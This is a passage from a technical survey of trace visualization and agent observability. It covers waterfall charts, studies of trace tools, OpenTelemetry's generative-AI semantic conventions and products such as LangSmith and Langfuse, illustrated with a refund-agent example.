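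In a waterfall, a loop appears as a staircase of alternating `chat` and tool rows. An operator can see that an agent has searched for the refund policy 40 times, but not whether it was stuck or narrowing its search. That depends on the queries, which the span names and times don't include. A flame graph would merge the 40 searches into one wide box, which quickly shows the loop's total time but removes the alternation that identifies it as a loop.

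When a parent agent gives parts of a task to several other agents at once, their bars overlap. The bar that ends last shows which agent the parent was waiting for. If a bar continues after the parent has moved on, the parent may have proceeded without that agent's result.

Errors are easy to find if the viewer marks spans whose status is Error. A waterfall may also reveal a missing step. If `issue_refund` appeared with no `search_policy` row before it, and the prompt did not already contain the policy, a reviewer could reasonably suspect that the agent had issued the refund without checking the policy. The refund run passes this check because the search comes before the refund.

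In their 2020 paper on the tool TraVista, Anand and colleagues list correctness debugging among the original purposes of single-trace tools, so waterfalls were never meant only for analyzing speed. A viewer can help with correctness debugging by showing from a trace's structure whether the right steps ran in the right order without errors.

### How engineers use waterfalls

Davidson and colleagues interviewed six people at two large internet companies. At each company, they interviewed someone who maintained the tracing system, someone who developed it and someone who only used it, all with at least five years' experience. They interviewed each person twice, for one to two hours each time. In the second interview, they watched participants use their own tools and asked them to explain their work and point out problems.

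Engineers most often used traces to work out which service contained the fault, and so which team to contact, but rarely to find the error in the code. All six started with summary measurements and moved to individual traces later, and many investigations never involved opening a trace. Engineers who did open one usually had a hypothesis to check, while the tools were designed for exploration. Some used their web browser's text search to find a span by name.

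Most participants had learned to ignore much of what the tools displayed, yet the details they wanted were often several clicks away or missing. To compare two traces, they opened them side by side in two browser windows. They noticed things that "don't look right" because they knew how the system normally behaved, which new users did not. Tracing systems often kept data for only a week or two, so it was difficult to repeat an old analysis.

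The researchers' review of 14 tools supports several of these complaints. They could confirm only one tool that let users search within a trace by anything other than service name. Only one flagged unusual traces and spans. None offered a full comparison of two individual traces, though two offered a partial one. The products may have changed since 2023.

The study had only six participants, four of whom worked on tracing tools, so it can identify problems but not establish how common they are. The researchers did not measure how quickly or accurately anyone solved a problem. Such measurements are rare. *I Don't Know What You Did Last Summer*, by Davidson and Mace, surveyed 822 recent papers on computer systems and found that most gave no attention to the parts that people use.

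Some of the complaints probably apply more strongly to people reviewing agents. Reviewers rely mostly on text in span attributes, which these tools showed only after a click and mostly could not search. Reviewers are also less likely to start with a hypothesis about a particular span, because a run with an unsound decision may contain no error or delay to suggest one.

### Charts with too many rows

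An agent run that makes 300 tool calls one at a time would also have 301 model calls and a root span, so its waterfall would have 602 rows. At 20 pixels per row, the chart would be about 12,000 pixels tall, or 11 full screens on an ordinary monitor.

Large traces do not fit on one screen, which Anand and colleagues consider the main drawback of the Gantt chart. The usual remedy is scrolling, but they think it is a bad one because the user never sees the whole trace at once. One engineer whom Davidson and colleagues interviewed did not bother trying to open very large traces in the interface. Of the 14 tools they examined, they confirmed that two loaded traces of more than 1,000 spans and two did not, but they could not determine this for the other ten. Most of the 35 interactive systems that Sakin and Isaacs reviewed let users zoom, pan and filter to focus on part of the chart.

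*Design and Evaluation of Scalable Representations of Communication in Gantt Charts* (Scully-Allison and Isaacs, 2021) describes a controlled experiment on how well people read dense charts. In these supercomputing charts, each row is a processor and diagonal lines between rows represent messages. The lines form patterns that can help an engineer recognize what the program is doing. In an "offset" pattern, each processor sends a message to another a fixed number of rows away. A "ring" is the same except that the messages wrap around at the end, and in an "exchange" pairs of processors send messages to each other. With more than a few hundred processors, the lines merge into a solid shape.

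The study compared three displays: the full chart, a zoomed-in part of it, and a new design that replaced the lines with a simplified symbol for the pattern. It recruited people online who had at least beginner-level programming experience and analyzed the answers of the 35 who passed the attention checks. Each participant got 96 questions, four for each of eight charts in each of the three displays. The main results came from the charts with 1,280 or 2,560 rows.

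Participants identified the type of pattern 41% of the time with the full chart, compared with 33% expected from guessing among three options. With the new symbols they averaged 59%. The zoomed-in chart did not differ significantly from the new symbols on this question. When participants judged whether a pattern was continuous or split into groups, median accuracy was 73% with the symbols and about chance with the other two displays. The zoomed-in chart was best for comparing how far apart the communicating processors were, though accuracy was below 65%. Only three of the 35 participants preferred the full chart.

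The experiment is good evidence that drawing everything at once can leave people answering barely better than chance, but it did not test experts using an interactive tool. The participants were new to such charts, saw still images and took a median of 3.1 seconds per answer. The experiment also tested lines, which most trace viewers replace with indentation. It is most relevant to systems in which many agents send each other messages, where a viewer might need lines between rows to show which agent informed which. A reviewer of a single agent's 602 rows instead has to find the one `chat` row that matters among 301 with the same name.

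### Comparing a trace with others

The waterfall of the refund run doesn't show whether eight seconds is slow for `search_policy`, which may take that long every time. Anand and colleagues designed TraVista to add this context from other traces to the waterfall. For each type of operation, it draws a histogram of durations across all traces and highlights the bar where the current trace falls. It marks rare events in black and common ones in white, draws thinner lines for unusual calls between services, and shows how many other requests a machine was handling at the time. In their example, a request to publish a post on a test social network was slow because of a delay in Redis, a program that stores data in memory. The histogram for the step that updates a user's timeline put this request well outside the normal range, and two rare events marked on that step both concerned Redis.

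The data came from 22,286 traces, but the paper contains only this worked example and a plan for a user study. According to the Contrast paper, Jaeger's maintainers later said they could include TraVista's displays only if users could choose which traces to compare against.

*Visualizing Request-Flow Comparison to Aid Performance Diagnosis in Distributed Systems* (Sambasivan, Shafer and colleagues, 2013) compares three ways to display the results of an automated diagnosis technique. The technique compares how requests moved through a system in two periods and identifies the changes most likely to explain a loss of performance. The displays show the two versions side by side, as a single diagram with the differences marked, or as an animation from one version to the other. In a study with 26 people, including developers of distributed systems, no display was best for every kind of problem,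 but each had advantages for some.

Leone and Traini (2023) point out in *Enhancing Trace Visualizations for Microservices Performance Analysis* that comparing traces takes a lot of work without a display designed for it. Response times often cluster around several values, perhaps because some requests find their data in a cache and others do not. An engineer has to open sample traces from each cluster and look for a feature found in only one of them. Leone and Traini propose a display that combines a tree of calls with a histogram of response times, so that selecting a call highlights the requests that made it. At the time, they had a partial prototype and had not evaluated it.

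Contrast, from 2026, compares two traces, one trace with a group, or two groups, with the groups chosen by the user. One of its displays, SpectroViz, has time on the horizontal axis and a row for each service. It shades each point by how often that service was on the critical path at that time in normal traces, then draws the suspect trace's critical path on top in red. A red bar on a white background marks work that rarely happens at that point, and the earliest such bar is a natural place to start looking.

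Anand, Fonseca and colleagues tested Contrast by adding faults to a small hotel-booking application, collecting 1,168 normal traces and 584 for each type of fault. When they delayed the search service by up to 10 milliseconds, SpectroViz showed a longer segment for that service and a later start for everything after it. When a service failed and the program tried again, the trace had extra segments at that point. When the service failed without a retry, the later segments were missing and the request finished early. In a separate set of traces from a system with connection failures, the median response time was 54 milliseconds for the failing group and 314 for the healthy group. Many of the failing requests ended quickly, so a short trace is not necessarily healthy.

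In these tests, the displays revealed faults whose locations the researchers already knew. No users took part, so the tests do not show whether an engineer who did not know a fault's location would find it faster with these displays than with a waterfall. SpectroViz also depends on complete traces. When connection failures left spans missing, the critical path was incomplete.

Comparing runs could also help a reviewer of agents. If most refund runs included a second policy search whenever the first returned a superseded page, a run without one would stand out. That run might still be sound, but the reviewer would know to check it. Timing alone would not be enough, however, because SpectroViz would draw two eight-second `search_policy` calls identically even if one returned the current page and the other the superseded page.

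Contrast handles differences in content separately, with a component called Parallax. Parallax gives a language model a summary of each group's structure, timings, log messages and attributes, and prompts it to describe the differences. In a test where some services were cut off from others, Parallax reported cache errors in 318 of the 584 traces and connection timeouts in the other 266, because the services had logged those messages. Its report on a set of production traces from Uber covered only structure and timing. Uber had anonymized those traces, and they contained almost nothing about what each request was for.

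## What the OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI record

A waterfall can show only what the instrumentation writes into the spans. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions fix the names, types and meanings of this data so that unrelated programs record it in the same way. For example, the convention for web requests puts the method under `http.request.method`. If one library used `method` and another used `verb`, every viewer would need extra code to handle both names.

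The conventions for generative AI ("the GenAI conventions") do the same for model calls, agents and tools. The developers of each library decide whether to follow them and which version to use. Many of the rules are only recommendations, so two libraries can both follow the conventions and still record very different amounts of data.

### From model calls to agents

OpenTelemetry's older conventions did not suit model calls. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, points out that `http.request.method` is meaningless for such a call. Developers want to know how many tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes) the call used, what it cost and whether the answer was good. In April 2024 OpenTelemetry formed a working group to write suitable conventions, which at first covered only calls from a program to a model.

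An early edition of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for Generative AI systems* linked to one page of rules, which covered spans for model requests, and advised developers to use the conventions only in limited, non-critical workloads. By December 2024 OpenTelemetry also had pages on events, metrics and two providers, but none on agents. It later defined an `invoke_agent` span, mainly for agents that run on a remote service, and afterward extended the conventions to agents that run inside the application.

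The table lists the main changes since then. The entries for version 1.41 match OpenTelemetry's own release notes. The entries for versions 1.37 to 1.39 come from Greptime, and those for 1.40 come from TinyFish, a company that sells web agents.

| Version | Main changes for agent traces |
|---|---|
| 1.37 | Attributes that hold a whole conversation replace separate events for each message |
| 1.38 | An event for the result of an evaluation |
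| 1.39 | Conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to outside tools |
| 1.40 | An attribute for the version of the agent |
| 1.41 | An `invoke_workflow` operation, separate spans for remote and in-process agents, an event for exceptions, and metrics for how quickly a model streams its reply |

The `invoke_workflow` operation came from a contributor, wrisa (2026), after discussion of a broader proposal for recording sessions and workflows. In 2025, another contributor had proposed three attributes to record the type, identifier and parent of each node in a graph of agents. An OpenTelemetry reviewer replied that the project does not recommend attributes that no convention uses, and asked for spans, metrics or events that would use them. The April 2026 edition of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes none of the three.

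### The span types

Each GenAI span has an attribute, `gen_ai.operation.name`, that identifies the type of operation. The span's name normally starts with the attribute's value. The agent page and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* together define these six operations, plus one for embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, used mainly for search).

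| Operation | What the span covers | Recommended span name | Span kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| `create_agent` | Setting up an agent, usually on a remote service | `create_agent` and the agent's name | Client |
| `invoke_agent` | One agent run | `invoke_agent` and the agent's name | Client for a remote agent, internal for one in the same program |
| `invoke_workflow` | A process that coordinates several agents or other model operations | `invoke_workflow` and the workflow's name | Internal |
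| `chat` | One model call | `chat` and the model's name | Client, or internal if the model runs in the same program |
| `retrieval` | A search for relevant information in a database or search system | `retrieval` and the data source's identifier | Client |
| `execute_tool` | One execution of a tool | `execute_tool` and the tool's name | Internal |

Spans are usually arranged as in the refund run. A coding assistant's trace in OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* has the same structure, with `execute_tool` spans for the tool calls.

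A `create_agent` span is rarely part of the run under review. On some remote services, a developer registers an agent and its instructions once, and applications then call it many times. The instructions may therefore be in a trace from months earlier, which may not have been kept. Libraries should record the agent's identifier and version on the `invoke_agent` span when they have them, and a reviewer can use these to find the right `create_agent` span.

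The detail a trace shows for `invoke_agent` depends heavily on whether the agent is remote. A library inside the shop's own program can create spans for every step. If the refund agent ran on another company's service, the shop's trace might contain one client span lasting 21 seconds and nothing beneath it, unless that company shared its own spans. When OpenTelemetry split the two cases in April 2026, it also removed the attributes for the response identifier and the responding model from the remote version, which makes sense because one agent run can include many responses.

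Whether instrumentation should report `invoke_workflow` depends on the framework, the library used to build the agents. CrewAI treats a "crew" of agents as a separate concept from an agent, so instrumentation should report the crew as a workflow. Google's ADK coordinates agents with another agent and already reports `invoke_agent`, so instrumentation for it should not report `invoke_workflow`. The same process can therefore have different root spans in different frameworks.

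The policy search in the refund run needs an `execute_tool` span because the model requested it as a tool call. If the tool's code queries a document database through an instrumented library, that query can have a `retrieval` span under the `execute_tool` span.

Tool calls are also the operations most likely to be missing from a trace. Model calls usually go through a few common libraries, which can create the spans, but an application often runs its tools with its own code. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add `execute_tool` spans by hand where automatic instrumentation doesn't cover them. If the shop's developers had not done so for `issue_refund`, the waterfall would show a gap of a fifth of a second between the third and fourth model calls.

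### How MCP calls join the trace

MCP is an open protocol that lets an agent program use tools that run in separate programs, called MCP servers. Suppose another team at the shop runs `search_policy` on such a server.

OpenTelemetry has a separate page of conventions for MCP, under which the server's spans join the agent's trace as follows:

1. The agent program starts a client span for the request. Its name combines the MCP method and the tool, as in `tools/call search_policy`.
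2. The program's MCP library writes the trace identifier and the client span's identifier into a metadata field of the request.
3. The server's library reads them and starts a server span with the same trace identifier and with the client span as its parent.
4. Anything the server does next, such as a database query, becomes a descendant of the server span.

Dapper used the same context propagation for remote calls. The identifiers go inside the message because MCP does not always run over HTTP. A server on the same computer can exchange messages with the agent program through standard input and output, which have no headers for the identifiers.

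If the agent's own library has already created an `execute_tool search_policy` span for the same call, the MCP library should add its attributes to that span instead of creating a second one. The refund run's waterfall would then gain one row below `search_policy` for the server, plus any rows showing how the eight seconds were spent.

This requires both programs to be instrumented and to send their spans to the same place. An outside company that runs an MCP server may accept the identifiers but not share its spans. An operator could not then see why the search was slow. A reviewer would lose less, because the agent program still receives the search result and can record it.

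### What a library should record

OpenTelemetry gives each attribute a requirement level, which specifies when a library should record it. The table shows the levels for three of the span types.

| Level | When to record it | `chat` | `execute_tool` | `retrieval` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Always | Operation name, provider name | Operation name | Operation name |
| Conditionally Required | Whenever a stated condition holds | Error type if the call failed; requested model and conversation identifier if available | Error type if the call failed | Error type if the search failed; data source, provider and model where they apply |
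| Recommended | By default, if the library can easily obtain it | Input and output token counts, finish reasons, the model that answered, settings such as temperature | Tool name, description, type and call identifier | The `top_k` setting, server address |
| Opt-In | Only if the user turns it on | Instructions, input messages, output messages, tool definitions | Arguments, result | Query text, documents |

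A local or remote `invoke_agent` span can also include the agent's name, identifier, version and description, along with token counts. Instructions and messages are opt-in on these spans too.

The first three levels mostly describe which software ran and how much work it did. Finish reasons record only why the model stopped producing text, not why it made a decision. Typical values are `stop`, when the reply was complete, and `tool_calls`, when the model was requesting a tool. In the refund run, a sound request to search again and the unsound request to issue the refund would both have the value `tool_calls`.

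Tool definitions describe every tool the model could have chosen. In the refund run, a reviewer could use them to check whether the agent had a tool for passing the case to staff. Early in April 2026, OpenTelemetry recommended leaving them out by default because of their size. Later that month, it relaxed the advice and recommended that libraries that record tool definitions leave out only the optional properties by default.

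Each entry in the opt-in attribute for retrieved documents should have at least an identifier and a relevance score, but it may not include the document's text. A reviewer could use the identifier to find the text of the policy page, provided nobody had edited or deleted the page since the run.

### The refund run in OpenTelemetry's terms

Earlier sections shortened the span names. Under the GenAI conventions, `get_order` would be `execute_tool get_order`, and each `chat` would include the model name, as in `chat shop-model`. The next table shows what a library might record by default. The model name and token counts are invented.

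| Span | Kind | Attributes recorded by default |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent refund-agent` | Internal | Provider, agent name, model; 7,000 input tokens, 500 output tokens |
| `chat shop-model` | Client | Provider, model; 1,000 input, 160 output; `tool_calls` |
| `execute_tool get_order` | Internal | Tool name, type `function`, call identifier |
| `chat shop-model` | Client | Provider, model; 1,250 input, 200 output; `tool_calls` |
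| `execute_tool search_policy` | Internal | Tool name, type `datastore`, call identifier |
| `chat shop-model` | Client | Provider, model; 2,300 input, 100 output; `tool_calls` |
| `execute_tool issue_refund` | Internal | Tool name, type `function`, call identifier |
| `chat shop-model` | Client | Provider, model; 2,450 input, 40 output; `stop` |

The token counts on `invoke_agent` are totals for the four model calls, so a cost report that adds up every span would count each token twice and report 14,000 input tokens.

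Token counts also reveal a little about the content. If the agent program sends the whole conversation each time, then

size of a tool result ≈ next prompt − previous prompt − previous reply

For the policy search this is 2,300 − 1,250 − 200 = 850 tokens, or about a page of text. A reviewer could conclude that the search returned something substantial, but not whether the policy page was current or superseded, since either would produce about the same number.

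If the shop turned on content capture, the third `chat` span would also have these attributes:

| Attribute | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| `gen_ai.system_instructions` | The agent's instructions, including the rule to refund only under the current policy |
| `gen_ai.input.messages` | The customer's request, the model's two tool requests, the order record and the superseded policy page |
| `gen_ai.output.messages` | The request to call `issue_refund` for $180 |
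| `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | Descriptions of the tools available to the model |

The word "superseded" would appear in three opt-in fields of the trace: the result on the `search_policy` span and the input messages of the third and fourth `chat` spans.

### Why text is off by default

An older edition of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* had a looser rule, under which libraries could capture prompts and replies as long as users could turn this off. The reasons for requiring an off switch included privacy, since people may type personal details they do not want in a monitoring system into an application, and limits on how much text such a system can handle.

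Under the current rule, which reverses the earlier default, libraries should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless a user opts in. In OpenTelemetry's vocabulary, "should not" is a strong recommendation rather than a ban, so a library can capture text by default without strictly breaking the conventions. Libraries that follow the rule usually let users opt in through the environment variable `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT`.

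OpenTelemetry's three reasons are storage cost, legal requirements, and the need for different access rules for operational and user data. The last is close to Dapper's reason for leaving out payloads.

Storage costs grow quickly with the length of a run, because each prompt repeats the conversation so far. If the first prompt has b tokens, each later prompt adds k, and the run has n model calls, the prompts together contain

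n·b + k·n(n − 1)/2

tokens. The refund run's four prompts add up to 7,000 tokens, although the longest has only 2,450. For a run with 301 model calls, a first prompt of 1,000 tokens and 500 more each time, the total is about 22.9 million tokens, while the final prompt has 151,000. At roughly four bytes per token, the prompts alone would take up around 90 megabytes. At the size of Dapper's average span, the run's 602 spans would take up about a quarter of a megabyte.

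Application developers can choose from three patterns:

1. Record no instructions, inputs or outputs. This is the default.
2. Record them as attributes on the spans. OpenTelemetry considers this best where volumes are manageable and either privacy rules do not apply or the trace store complies with them, as in testing before release.
3. Store the text elsewhere and put a reference to it on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for production systems with a lot of data or sensitive data, since the separate store can have its own access rules.

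The external-storage pattern suits reviewers best in principle. A reviewer could have permission to read the text while most engineers saw only the spans, and a store could save each message once instead of repeating it for every later call. But this is the least complete part of the conventions. The April 2026 edition still had a "TODO" in place of a common way to record references to stored text, so one company's viewer has no standard way to find text stored by another company's library.

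To support external storage, a library can offer a hook that runs the developer's own code on the text before the library records it. OpenTelemetry recommends running the hook whether or not the sampler keeps the trace. A team that keeps 1 in 100 traces could therefore store the text of every run, although most runs would have no saved spans to go with it.

The hook can also change the text, for example by removing a customer's name, and the library should then record the changed version. Libraries may also let users filter or shorten messages, and trace stores often limit the size of an attribute. No standard attribute on a model call indicates these changes. If a hook or size limit removed the line that marked the policy page as superseded, a reviewer might conclude that the agent had no warning.

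### Whole conversations instead of single messages

Before version 1.37, a library that captured text recorded a separate event for each message. In the refund run, the prompts of the four model calls contain 2, 4, 6 and 8 messages, counting the agent's instructions as one. With the four replies, that makes 24 events for a conversation of nine messages. To show what the third model call received, a viewer had to find its six prompt events and put them in order.

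Version 1.37 replaced these events with the attributes for instructions, input messages and output messages. The input messages must be in the order the program sent them. Each message has a role, such as user or tool, and consists of parts, which can be text, a tool request with its arguments, or a tool's result. A request and its result share an identifier, so a reader can match them even if the model requested several tools at once.

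In programming languages that do not yet support structured values on spans, libraries should store the messages as a JSON string. This keeps everything, but many viewers display it as raw JSON, which is hard to read. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, libraries can also put the details of a whole request in a single opt-in event, which a team can store separately from its traces.

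The version 1.37 format is clearly better for reviewers because one span now contains both what the model received and what it produced. Adoption will take time, since libraries written for version 1.36 or earlier should continue to produce the old format by default and switch only when a user sets an environment variable to `gen_ai_latest_experimental`. In March 2026, OpenTelemetry's own Python library for OpenAI models supported the 1.37 format only through this setting.

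The setting also selects the newest version of the conventions that a library supports. Traces from before and after a library update may therefore use different names, and a search written for one set of names may miss traces that use the other.

### Recording an evaluation

Version 1.38 added the `gen_ai.evaluation.result` event, which records a judgment about a model's output. A person or a program can make this judgment during the run or long afterwards. The event contains the evaluation's name, a numerical score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", and optionally an explanation. It should point to the span of the evaluated operation, or give the identifier of the model's response if the span's identifier is not available.

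A reviewer can use this event to record a verdict on a step. In the refund run, a reviewer could attach an evaluation named "policy basis" to the third `chat` span, with the label "fail" and the explanation that the only policy in the prompt was out of date. Anyone who opens the trace in a viewer that supports the event would then see the verdict next to that step.

The conventions leave the criteria to whoever runs the evaluation. An automatic check might give the agent's final reply a "pass" for relevance, and a run with several such passes could look approved even though nobody checked the refund. Readers need to know what the evaluation tested for the label to be useful.

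### Status in October 2026

OpenTelemetry has moved the GenAI conventions out of its main collection and into a separate repository, which it created on May 5, 2026. By late that month, the repository had 123 open issues. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article from the vendor TrueFoundry, dates the move to June and explains that it lets the group revise the conventions and number their versions independently. By September, OpenTelemetry's original page contained only a notice, *Moved*, directing readers to the new location.

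The conventions still have Development status, so names and rules may change. In the April 2026 edition, the only attributes of a model call marked stable were the error type and the server's address and port, which all come from OpenTelemetry's general conventions. TinyFish found no public timetable for making the rest stable.

The new repository had no official release as of August 21, 2026, so Wang was describing work in progress. In June, the OpenTelemetry repository also had "TODO" in place of a schema URL, which a library attaches to its data to identify the version of the conventions it follows. The numbered versions up to 1.41 remain available, but a library that follows the newer text has no released version to cite.

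### Plans, approvals and other things a reviewer looks for

The six span types do not cover several steps that reviewers care about. These are when an agent makes a plan, relies on information saved from an earlier run, or writes down its reasons, and when a staff member approves an action or a guardrail intervenes. A guardrail is an automatic check that can block or change what an agent does.

| Concept | Status |
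|---|---|
| Evaluation | Defined, as an event |
| Plan | No span type in version 1.41; the new repository has one, but not yet in a release |
| Memory | No operation in version 1.41; the new repository has some, but not yet in a release |
| Position in a graph of agents | Proposed in 2025 as attributes, which are absent from the April 2026 agent page |
| Approval by a person | No span, event or attribute |
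| Guardrail or policy check | No span type or attribute in version 1.41 |
| Rationale | No attribute of its own; any reasons the model wrote can appear only in the opt-in messages |

Wang describes plan spans and memory operations as part of the new repository. A plan span would show when an agent made a plan, but a reviewer would also need the plan's text to judge whether later steps followed it.

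TinyFish argues that the conventions suit a developer looking for bugs much better than an auditor. The agent's name, identifier and version show which software ran, but no attribute shows who authorized it to act or within what limits. A library can record a tool call's arguments and result, but it can't record whether a policy permitted the call or link a person's approval to the specific action they approved. In the refund run, a trace that follows the conventions would be the same whether or not a manager reviewed the case and approved the refund during the 2.5 seconds of the third model call.

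The criticism of the vocabulary is fair, but new attributes would solve only part of the problem. An attribute such as "approved by" would contain whatever the program wrote there. The auditor's verdict in *Auditable Agents* also depends on a guarantee that nobody has tampered with the evidence, which an ordinary span attribute doesn't provide.

Developers can create their own spans without waiting for a convention. The shop could add an `approve_refund` span with the manager's identifier and the order number. A reviewer who knew the shop's system would understand it, but a general-purpose viewer would show it as another row with an unfamiliar name.

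## How agent observability tools adopted the span tree

Developers often inspect an agent's trace in a product made for model calls, which vendors call an agent or LLM observability tool, rather than in Jaeger or another general viewer. These tools keep Dapper's span tree, sometimes under another name, and most store by default the text that Dapper's engineers deliberately left out.

### The unit each tool records

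LangSmith, made by the company LangChain, records each piece of work, such as a model call, a tool call or a document search, as a run. LangChain tells readers who know OpenTelemetry to think of a run as a span. LangSmith rejects any runs beyond 25,000 in a trace, but an agent run with 300 tool calls would use only about 2% of that limit. Each user message starts a new trace, which also covers everything the agent does in response. If the customer in the refund run wrote back with a question, the agent's answer would be in a second trace. Developers join the traces of one conversation into a "thread" by giving them the same identifier.

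Langfuse, an open-source tool, calls its unit an observation. Observations nest inside each other, and Langfuse's *Concepts* describes storing them in what is conceptually a single table with one row per observation. Each row also has a copy of facts about the whole trace, such as the user's identifier. This layout suits searches across many runs, such as finding every `issue_refund` call in a month, while Dapper's layout of one row per trace suits fetching a particular trace.

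In August 2025, Nimar (2025), in *Additional Observation Types for More Meaningful Span Context*, announced seven new types of observation. According to Langfuse's *Observation Types*, there are now ten:

- `event`, `span` and `generation`, for a moment, a timed piece of work and a model call
- `agent`, `tool` and `chain`, where a chain links steps, for example by passing search results to a model
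- `retriever` and `embedding`
- `evaluator` and `guardrail`

A `retriever` only looks something up, while a `tool` may also change something. If the shop's developers labeled `search_policy` a `retriever` and `issue_refund` a `tool`, a reviewer could hide the retrievers and focus on steps that might have changed something. None of the ten types is specifically for a plan or a person's approval.

Arize Phoenix, another open-source viewer, works with OpenInference, a set of attribute names and instrumentation libraries also made by Arize AI. Each OpenInference span is an ordinary OpenTelemetry span with an attribute for its kind, such as LLM, tool, chain, embedding or agent. Traceloop's OpenLLMetry also produces OpenTelemetry spans, but it only collects and exports them and has no storage or viewer of its own (Morph's *OpenLLMetry*).

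MLflow, a long-established open-source platform for managing machine-learning work, has a tracing feature. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, has included tracing since its release in March 2025. By default, it sends traces to OpenAI's viewer. Its span types include handoffs, in which one agent passes the conversation to another, and guardrails.

| Tool | Unit | How units nest | Types | Inputs and outputs stored by default? | Relation to OpenTelemetry |
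|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangSmith | Run | Runs inside runs; traces can form a thread | Include `llm`, `tool`, `retriever` | Yes, through its integrations | Own format; also accepts OpenTelemetry data |
| Langfuse | Observation | Observations inside observations; traces can form a session | Ten, listed above | Yes, through its Python decorator | Its libraries build on OpenTelemetry |
| Phoenix with OpenInference | Span with a kind | Parent and child spans | Include LLM, agent, tool, chain, embedding | Yes, with settings to hide them | OpenTelemetry spans with OpenInference's attribute names |
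| OpenLLMetry | Span | Parent and child spans | Include workflow, task, agent, tool | Yes, with a setting to stop it | A set of OpenTelemetry instrumentation libraries |
| MLflow Tracing | Span | Parent and child spans | Include agent, tool, retriever, chat model | Yes, for functions the developer marks for tracing | Compatible spans with some MLflow attribute names |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Span | Parent and child spans; traces can form a group | Include agent, generation, function, handoff, guardrail | Yes, with a setting to stop it | Own format, which other libraries can convert |

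All six tools store text by default, whereas under the GenAI conventions libraries should record it only after a user opts in. If a shop uses one of these tools with the tool's usual library, its traces will probably include the text of the policy page. If the shop sends spans from a library that follows the conventions, the input and output boxes on the same screens may be empty.

"Input" can also mean a function's arguments rather than the prompt. Langfuse's Python decorator, a label that programmers put on a function to trace it, records the function's arguments and return value. If the shop put it on a function that takes an order number and builds the prompt internally, the recorded input would be the order number. The reviewer would need the observation for the model call to see the prompt.

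### Translating one tool's spans into another's

Each project chose its own names for much the same data. *GenAI Observability · Reference*, which compares four sets of names side by side, attributes the differences to the projects' audiences: OpenTelemetry's names are meant to be vendor-neutral, OpenInference's to suit evaluation tools, OpenLLMetry's to make instrumentation fast, and Langfuse's to fit its own product. The projects are converging on OpenTelemetry's names, but unevenly.

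A viewer that accepts spans from other tools therefore has to translate their attribute names into its own. Langfuse's *OpenTelemetry (OTEL) for LLM Observability* includes a table of these mappings. To fill the input box for a step, Langfuse looks for its own attribute, then for `gen_ai.prompt`, OpenInference's `input.value` or MLflow's `mlflow.spanInputs`. The table does not list `gen_ai.input.messages`, the name OpenTelemetry introduced in version 1.37. If the software follows the table exactly, a prompt under that name would end up in a general metadata section, where a reviewer could read it but not filter by it.

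Langfuse also repairs incomplete spans instead of rejecting them:

1. If a span has an unknown type, such as `llm`, Langfuse tries to work out the type from other attributes, such as `gen_ai.operation.name`.
2. If that fails and the span names a model, it becomes a `generation`. Otherwise it becomes a plain `span`.
3. If the start or end time is missing, Langfuse copies the other one, so the step appears to take no time.
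4. If both are missing, it uses the time at which the data arrived.

These rules keep a trace readable when a library records spans poorly, but some of the types and times shown may not come from the agent program.

Translation can also fail. SigNoz describes a developer who sent standard OpenTelemetry data to Phoenix and found that it labeled every span "unknown." SigNoz sells a competing product, so it has an interest in telling this story, and either project may have changed since. Still, the problem is likely, because a viewer can receive a span without recognizing its attributes.

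### Why developers borrowed the design

Langfuse modeled its data on OpenTelemetry's before adopting the software. Its *Observability Data Model*, which documents an earlier version, calls the model "inspired by OpenTelemetry". *OpenTelemetry (OTel) for LLM Observability* (Marc, 2024) examined the standard for LLM applications in October 2024, and Langfuse later added an endpoint that accepted data from other OpenTelemetry libraries.

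In May 2025, Langfuse (2025) rebuilt its Python library on OpenTelemetry and gave two reasons. OpenTelemetry already handled context propagation, so a new span would automatically nest under the current operation. Spans from other libraries with OpenTelemetry instrumentation would also appear in the right place in the same trace.

By default, Langfuse's library now exports mainly spans related to language models, so the shop might have to change a filter to see a database query made by `search_policy`. An operator investigating the eight-second search would want to see that query, but a reviewer would usually need only the search's result.

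LangWatch, which makes a similar product, had written its own spans and its own software for sending them. *New Python SDK Brings Native OpenTelemetry to GenAI Observability* describes the old data structures as inconsistent and hard to move to other tools, and complains about having to "babysit" the exporter. LangWatch switched to OpenTelemetry to free up time for other features. The post advertises the new library, but its account of the trouble the old one caused is believable.

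Developers could also reuse existing storage and viewers. OpenLLMetry doesn't need its own because Datadog, Grafana Tempo, Honeycomb, Jaeger and Langfuse can all receive its spans. Langfuse notes that a team can send the same trace to Langfuse to study the model calls and to Datadog to monitor its servers.

Siddharth, Garai and colleagues (2026) at IBM make a similar point in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, a paper on agents that help staff monitor computer systems. They instrumented five of their agents with software that builds on OpenTelemetry, so the agents produce the same kind of data as the systems they monitor, and the same tools can analyze both. The agents did not yet pass the trace context to one another. Each wrote a separate log, and anyone following a request across several agents had to join the logs.

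The last reason is that nested calls look like nested spans. Wang and colleagues, who built their agent monitor on OpenInference, write that the span structure "closely matches agent execution" and that the parent-child links record how one operation led to another. In the refund run, though, the third `chat` span and the `issue_refund` call requested in it are siblings under `invoke_agent`, so the parent links alone do not connect the model's decision to the action.

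Most of these reasons concern building and running a tool. Developers could reuse a lot, and an agent's steps fit the format well enough. The resulting chart may still be a poor place to judge an agent's decisions, and the viewers' later additions suggest that many users wanted something else.

### The common screen

The usual screen comes from service tracing. Honeycomb's *Trace Waterfall* describes a screen with four areas: the trace's identifier, a summary, the waterfall, and a sidebar with details of the selected span. Agent tools have much the same arrangement, with more room for text. A reviewer reading the refund run would typically go through these steps:

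1. Find the run in a table of traces, using filters such as the agent's name or a date.
2. Open it. One side of the screen shows the tree, with labels for duration, token counts and cost.
3. Select a step. The other side shows its input and output. The third `chat` would show the superseded policy page and the refund request.
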